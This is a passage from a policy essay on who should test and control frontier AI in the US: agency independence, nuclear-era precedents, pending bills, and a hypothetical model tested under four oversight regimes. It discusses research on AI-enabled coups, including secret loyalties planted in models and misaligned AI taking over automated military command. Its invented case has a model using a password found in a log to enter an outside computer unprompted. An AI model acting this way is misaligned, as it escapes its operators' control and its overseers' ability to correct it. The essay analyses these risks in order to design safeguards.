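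His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then, as the Associated Press reported in November. A president is entitled to direct the executive branch, and civilian control in its older sense requires someone to do so. Having CAISI's staff report to a White House office is a problem because the arrangement is informal. Congress can demand a written order and a successor can cancel it, but outsiders may never learn that an official phoned to suggest a milder conclusion.

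Larger civilian agencies were no more independent during the Anthropic dispute. Within days of the President's post of 27 February, the Treasury and the departments of State, Health and Human Services, and Veterans Affairs moved to stop using Claude. The reason given in one State Department message was "[p]er POTUS", meaning the President. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress had created to regulate independently, refused a request to use Claude.

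If the United States had already had a civilian agency with the power to license AI models, the President could have told it to refuse Anthropic a licence, which would have hurt the company far more than losing a contract. A civilian agency's independence matters more as its powers grow, and critics who worry mainly about industry capture can miss this.

Governments can also misuse international bodies. In 1999 newspapers revealed that American intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The reports gave Iraq some evidence for its long-standing accusation that the inspectors were spying. At the end of that year the UN replaced the inspectorate with one staffed by UN employees instead of experts on loan from governments.

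### An army that obeys one person

So far these abuses have needed many people's cooperation. Officials had to carry out the order against Anthropic, and some could have objected. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges 2026), a study for the research organisation Forethought, considers what would happen if AI took over the work of people who might refuse.

Armies depend on obedience, but soldiers can still use some judgement. An officer can question an order that doesn't fit the situation, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is plainly illegal. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government, members of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

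Torges describes how automation could remove this protection from the bottom up. When a pilot directs several drones, the drones replace human wingmen who might have hesitated. The next step is a lead drone that receives a general instruction, such as suppressing the air defences in an area, and divides the work among the others. If this continued up the chain of command, one person at the top could control the whole force. A hacker, a leader planning a coup or a misaligned AI system would then need to take over only that one position.

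Suppose an illegal order has to pass through ten officers, each with a 20% chance of refusing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is about 11%. Ten copies of the same AI model would probably all obey or all refuse.

States with nuclear weapons have faced a similar problem, and Torges draws three kinds of safeguard from their experience:

- **Integrity of command** means that forces act only on genuine orders. It relies on cryptographic checks and secure communications, much as coded locks on nuclear weapons do.
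- **Containment** limits how much of the force any one part can reach, and avoids giving every part the same weakness. An army could, for example, use different models in different units.
- **Soundness of command** is a check on the orders themselves. A second person might have to approve an attack, or systems lower down might refuse orders on narrow grounds such as illegality.

Commanders have good reasons to accept safeguards that stop an enemy or a faulty machine from taking over their forces. They often resist safeguards against their own abuse of power, which limit what they can do and usually need their agreement. American nuclear practice fits this pattern fairly well. Two officers must act together to launch a missile, but the President can order a launch without anyone else's consent. Coded locks on the weapons complicate the picture a little, since presidents wanted them and many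 officers did not, but people still seem to prefer safeguards that restrict their subordinates to ones that restrict themselves.

Torges builds on *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, which identifies three ways AI could help a small group seize power. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Insiders could give a model a secret loyalty that persists as the model spreads through the government and the armed forces. Or a few people could have sole access to models far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion and hacking. The plotters might be politicians, military officers or company executives. As safeguards, the paper recommends rules against AI systems assisting a coup, independent audits for secret loyalties, and access to the best models for more than one institution.

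All this work consists of scenarios, and much of it depends on AI that can replace most of an army or a civil service, but it is still relevant to who should test military AI now. A defence department has strong reason to check that outsiders can't hijack its systems, but much less reason to check whether the systems would refuse an illegal order from its own leadership. A civilian regulator could not use Europe's AI Act to inspect systems built only for military use.

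Somebody would also have to decide when a military AI should refuse an order. If a company decided, Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives would have some merit, and if his department decided, commanders would be setting the limits on their own power. A legislature is the most defensible choice, because it is elected and doesn't command the troops. The rules would have to be narrow, since a weapon that refuses too readily could get soldiers killed, and an enemy might learn to trigger the refusal.

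### What protects independence

Lawmakers have three main ways to make an agency harder to bend, and recent American experience has exposed gaps in all of them.

Fixed terms keep a new president from replacing the leadership at once. Members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission serve staggered five-year terms, and the law allows a president to remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. President Trump nevertheless dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025. Since 2020 the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect such officials from removal, so a fixed term in an American law may offer little protection by itself.

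The Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office, is in a stronger position because he serves a 15-year term and only Congress can remove him. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. An AI office built on this model could test systems and publish the results, but it couldn't order a company to hold back a release.

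Separate funding stops a government from punishing an agency through its budget. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its costs from the companies it regulates. An AI agency that did the same might come to depend on the few frontier developers, unless the law fixed the fees and made them compulsory. Separate funding also doesn't help if the agency's leaders won't use it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its funds from the Federal Reserve instead of Congress's yearly budget, yet in February 2025 its acting director declined to request more and told the staff to stop most of their work.

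*A duty to report to the legislature* is probably the cheapest of the three and the easiest to add to an existing body. It works best when the report doesn't have to go through the White House first. The National Transportation Safety Board, for example, must send its budget requests to Congress and the President at the same time, and no other official may require prior approval. Congress could require CAISI and the NSA to deliver their model assessments in the same way, with classified parts going to members and staff who have clearances. It could also require both agencies to list any changes requested by officials outside the testing team. The White House could still ask for a milder conclusion, but the agency would have to disclose the request in its report.

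## Dividing the powers among several bodies

An agency that reports honestly to Congress can still test for the wrong danger or be too lenient with a supplier it needs. Many proposals therefore divide the six powers so that, for example, the people who test a model don't also decide whether to release it. The United States has run two such arrangements for decades, both in the nuclear field.

### One admiral, two departments

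Naval Reactors, the US Navy's reactor programme, is responsible for the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers from design to disposal. Its director answers to both the Navy and the Energy Department. Hyman Rickover, the naval officer who built the programme, held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission from 1949 and stayed until 1982. President Reagan then formalised the arrangement in an executive order that gave the director an eight-year term, and Congress later put it into law.

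Holding two posts gave Rickover unusual freedom. He could ask the commission for something as a naval officer and approve it as a commission official, or use the commission's authority to turn down another admiral. The programme therefore reports to both the navy and the commission, but it concentrates technical decisions in one person.

Rickover interviewed every officer who wanted to join the Navy's nuclear program. He placed representatives in shipyards and factories who reported directly to him, and read carbon copies of the letters his staff typed. Crews had to understand the physics of their reactor, and outside examiners tested them on it. He went to sea on the first trials of nearly every nuclear submarine.

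The Navy counts more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. If accidents happen at a constant rate, that record puts the rate below about one in 2,300 reactor-years, with 95% confidence. The Soviet navy had several fatal reactor accidents. Two American nuclear submarines, *Thresher* and *Scorpion*, sank in the 1960s with 228 people aboard. The Navy doesn't blame a reactor accident for either loss, but *Thresher*'s reactor probably shut down during flooding and the crew couldn't restart it in time.

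The programme has had other lapses. In 1985 the Secretary of the Navy censured Rickover for taking gifts worth more than $60,000 from General Dynamics, which built submarines. In 2014 the Navy expelled at least 34 sailors for cheating on exams at a reactor training site.

I doubt the whole model would transfer to AI. Naval Reactors has worked almost entirely with one type of reactor, the Navy operates all of these reactors, and engineers can calculate how they will behave. Frontier models are built by several competing companies and used by millions of people, and nobody can predict from theory how the models will behave. But an AI tester could copy the practice of using resident inspectors who report to headquarters. The NSA Director also holds two posts, but both are in the Department of Defense, so the arrangement doesn't add a view from outside the department.

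### Civilian designers and military owners

The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) designs, builds and certifies US nuclear weapons, while the armed forces say what they need and hold the finished weapons. Since 1986 a joint Nuclear Weapons Council has settled questions between them. A Defense Department official chairs the council, and most of its members come from that department.

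The yearly safety review is the clearest success. The directors of the three weapons laboratories each report on the weapons they are responsible for and state whether the country needs a nuclear test to resolve any doubt about them. By law, the Energy and Defense secretaries can add comments but must pass the directors' reports to the President unaltered. Teams of experts also challenge each laboratory's conclusions. The last American nuclear test was in 1992, and over the next three decades the reviewers found no technical need for another.

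Production has gone much worse. In 2012 the NNSA found that the equipment for a planned uranium plant in Tennessee would not fit inside the building, and the redesign cost about half a billion dollars. Two years later a panel appointed by Congress concluded that the NNSA's form of governance had failed. The agency and its parent department had overlapping staffs, so it was often unclear who was in charge, and Pentagon officials didn't trust the NNSA to finish its projects. The council existed throughout, but its regular meetings couldn't make up for confused responsibility inside one of its members.

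### Who would hold which power

Current AI proposals divide the work in several ways. Under one plan, from the Federation of American Scientists, the Department of Defense would choose the federally funded research centres that check the NSA's assessments. This arrangement is modelled on FedRAMP, the government's scheme for approving cloud services, in which assessors check a product and agencies decide whether to authorise it.

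The Pentagon would therefore be choosing who checks its own agency. Federal rules also require each centre to have a long-term strategic relationship with the agency that supports it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*. In September the Federation's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) had also proposed a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies now run their own safety tests or choose the firms that run them.

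Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Several would assign evaluation to a particular department:

- **Commerce.** A House draft from June would write CAISI into law and authorise $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes. The draft also has NIST, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation set up a shared testbed.
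- **Energy.** The ATOMIC Act would have the national laboratories test whether models reveal sensitive nuclear information, deceive people or act unpredictably when the stakes are high. According to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*, it covers companies that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years, and they would have to give access.
- **Private verifiers.** The FRONTIER Act, from the same two House members as the June draft, would make frontier developers publish risk plans, report incidents and submit to independent verification. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has long promoted this model, explains that the government would license the verifiers and could revoke a licence when their work proves unreliable.
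- **Homeland Security.** A bill introduced after the Hugging Face attack would let that department order the shutdown of systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed an Energy Department evaluation programme in 2025, with heavy daily fines for developers that refused to take part. A year later they were pressing for a vote on their AI legislation, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The Super Intelligence Force might take a different approach, as Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

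The yearly defence authorisation bill concerns the military's own use of AI. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over weapons and ways for people to monitor and stop them. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would ban AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not from choosing nuclear targets. It would also create a repository for failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that systems work against an enemy who adapts, but the administration had asked to cut that office's budget by two thirds. The draft is less specific about domestic surveillance than rival Democratic bills, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI.

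| Proposal | Who tests | Who can stop a release or use | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists | Research centres the Pentagon appoints, as a check on the NSA | Nobody new | Published proposal |
| House draft on CAISI | CAISI | Nobody new | Most of the package passed the science committee in July; no report of a floor vote |
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers | Government, apparently only when a catastrophe is imminent | A sponsor is rewriting it |
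| ATOMIC Act | Energy Department laboratories | Nobody new | Introduced |
| Shutdown bill | No new tester reported | Homeland Security | Introduced in July |
| Senate committee's defence bill | Pentagon's testing office | Pentagon, for its own systems | House and Senate negotiating a final text |

None of the bills has a clear path to passage. Representative Jay Obernolte, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, hoped in September for a hearing in November and a combined bill ready for a vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By 1 December his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was revising the Act and might go ahead without him. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and would add audits of AI that helps build new models. Sponsors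 would have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January.

The defence bill is more likely to become law because Congress passes one almost every year. The House had approved its version by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). But Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes disputes over total spending and military action against Iran, and lawmakers also want to attach limits on chip exports. Negotiators could still change or drop the limits on military AI.

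### One model under four arrangements

An invented case shows how much these divisions matter. A company called Alder finishes its own tests of a new model on day 0. It plans to give the model to trusted partners on day 30 and to the public on day 60. It has three results:

1. *Hacking:* the model completes 70% of a set of attacks. Suppose the government's threshold is 50%.
2. *Biology:* 61 of 170 volunteers using the model wrote a workable plan for a difficult laboratory procedure, compared with 51 of 170 without it. That is a gain of 6 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 16. A trial four times as large would halve that uncertainty and take six weeks.
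3. *Control:* in one of 500 long runs, the model found a password in a log file and used it to enter a computer outside the test. Nobody had told it to. If one in 500 is the true rate, a tester who repeats the task 100 times has only an 18% chance of seeing it happen. A 95% chance would take about 1,500 runs.

The days below are my assumptions about how each arrangement would work.

| Arrangement | When one official body knows all three results | Who can delay release | What the government publishes | Likeliest thing to miss |
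|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present US order | Possibly never | Alder, or the White House through pressure | Probably nothing | Whether the biology gain is real |
| Civilian licensing agency | Day 0 | The agency, subject to the courts | A decision with reasons on day 75 | Secret intelligence and military versions |
| Commission with a military liaison committee | Day 0 | The commission, unless the President overrules it | The vote and a summary | The real reasons for an override |
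| International inspectorate | Day 90, if the national regulator passes them on | Nobody directly | Whether the country followed the rules | The unauthorised action |

#### The present order

Alder asks on day 0 whether the scheme covers its model, and the NSA Director decides on day 10 that it does. The officials he consulted may learn the hacking score. Alder has an agreement with CAISI, which reviews the biology result and agrees by day 25 that it is ambiguous. The Super Intelligence Force expects to hear about the password at once, but no law requires Alder to report it. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes a fourth body, the clearinghouse headed by the Treasury, which can receive any software flaws the model finds.

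By day 30 several offices may each have some of the information, and the partners get the model on time. Clayton could bring the offices together, and the White House could press Alder to wait, as it did with Anthropic. But no official has to consider the three results together, and nobody has to pay for the larger biology trial.

#### A civilian licensing agency

Here Alder can't release the model without a licence, so it submits a safety case with all three results on day 0. This resembles the "release gate" that Belfield describes, where a regulator can ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before it approves a release. On day 14 the agency orders the larger biology trial and 1,500 more agent runs, and both finish by day 56. NSA staff on loan advise the agency on the hacking result by day 20.

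On day 75 the agency allows the release on condition that the model refuses certain biology questions and customers restrict what its agents can access. The agency publishes its reasons, and Alder can challenge them in court. If the larger trial shows the same 6-point gain, the interval will run from about 1 to 11 points, so the agency will know that the model helps, though perhaps not by much.

The trusted partners have waited 45 days longer than planned for a tool that finds flaws in their systems, and attackers may have found some of those flaws first. The agency also depends on what the NSA chooses to tell it and never sees the version that Alder is preparing for the armed forces.

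#### A commission with a military liaison committee

The third design borrows the AEC's arrangement, in which military representatives could see relevant work and appeal decisions. The commission receives Alder's safety case on day 0, and the liaison committee receives it on day 1. On day 10 the committee secretly warns the commission that foreign hackers are already using the kind of flaw the model finds. On day 14 the commissioners still vote three to two to hold the model until the biology trial ends.

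The committee appeals through the Secretary of Defense. On day 21 the President gives a few operators of power and water systems the model immediately and keeps the delay for everyone else. This is arguably the best result of the four, since defenders get help and the trial goes ahead. The public learns of the vote and the exception but not the intelligence behind it. The appeal might have looked the same to outsiders if the armed forces had simply wanted the model for themselves.

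#### An international inspectorate

The inspectors know before day 0 that Alder has done a very large training run, because they monitor its data centre, but they don't know what the model can do. A national regulator tests the model and reports on day 90, a month after the public release, whether Alder followed the agreed safeguards. The inspectorate can't delay the release. If the country kept breaking the rules, other members could restrict its supply of chips.

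The inspectorate would probably miss the password incident unless the regulator mentioned it. But it would give a rival government some outside assurance about Alder's training run, which none of the domestic arrangements can offer. An inspectorate needs a domestic regulator to do the testing, so it would have to supplement one of the other designs.

### What splitting costs

The present order leaves a gap in the handling of Alder's biology result, because CAISI can study it but has no power to act on it. Most of the civilian proposals leave another gap, because they don't cover the military versions of commercial models. The Senate committee's defence bill would partly fill this second gap with testers who work for the Pentagon.

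Other tests may overlap. If several of the bills passed, the same model could face the NSA's benchmark, CAISI's evaluation, a nuclear-risk test at an Energy Department laboratory and a private verifier. The Energy Department has also built a platform on which power companies and others can attack models to find their weaknesses, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. Some repetition is useful, and the nuclear laboratories deliberately check each other's work, but four teams running the same hacking test without sharing anything would mostly waste money.

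Agencies that work in the same field also compete for control of it, as the dispute between CAISI and the National Cyber Director showed. Congress has the same problem. The June draft was split into separate bills because it would otherwise have gone to as many as eight House committees. After the election, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their jurisdiction, according to Semafor reporting cited by Lau and colleagues.

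It is harder to assign blame for a failure when several offices have each done their own part. If a terrorist used Alder's model to make a toxin, the NSA could say its job was to measure the model's hacking ability, CAISI could say it had no power to stop the release, and Alder could say the government had tested the model. In the Navy's reactor programme, one director would be responsible for a failure.

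Even in a divided system, one official could be responsible for collecting every test result before a release, listing what nobody has tested and signing the list. That official wouldn't need the power to run the tests or block the model. Congress could also copy a rule from nuclear weapons work, which requires that the laboratory directors' reports reach the President unaltered. The list would then include the password incident, and whoever allowed the release couldn't later claim not to have known about it.
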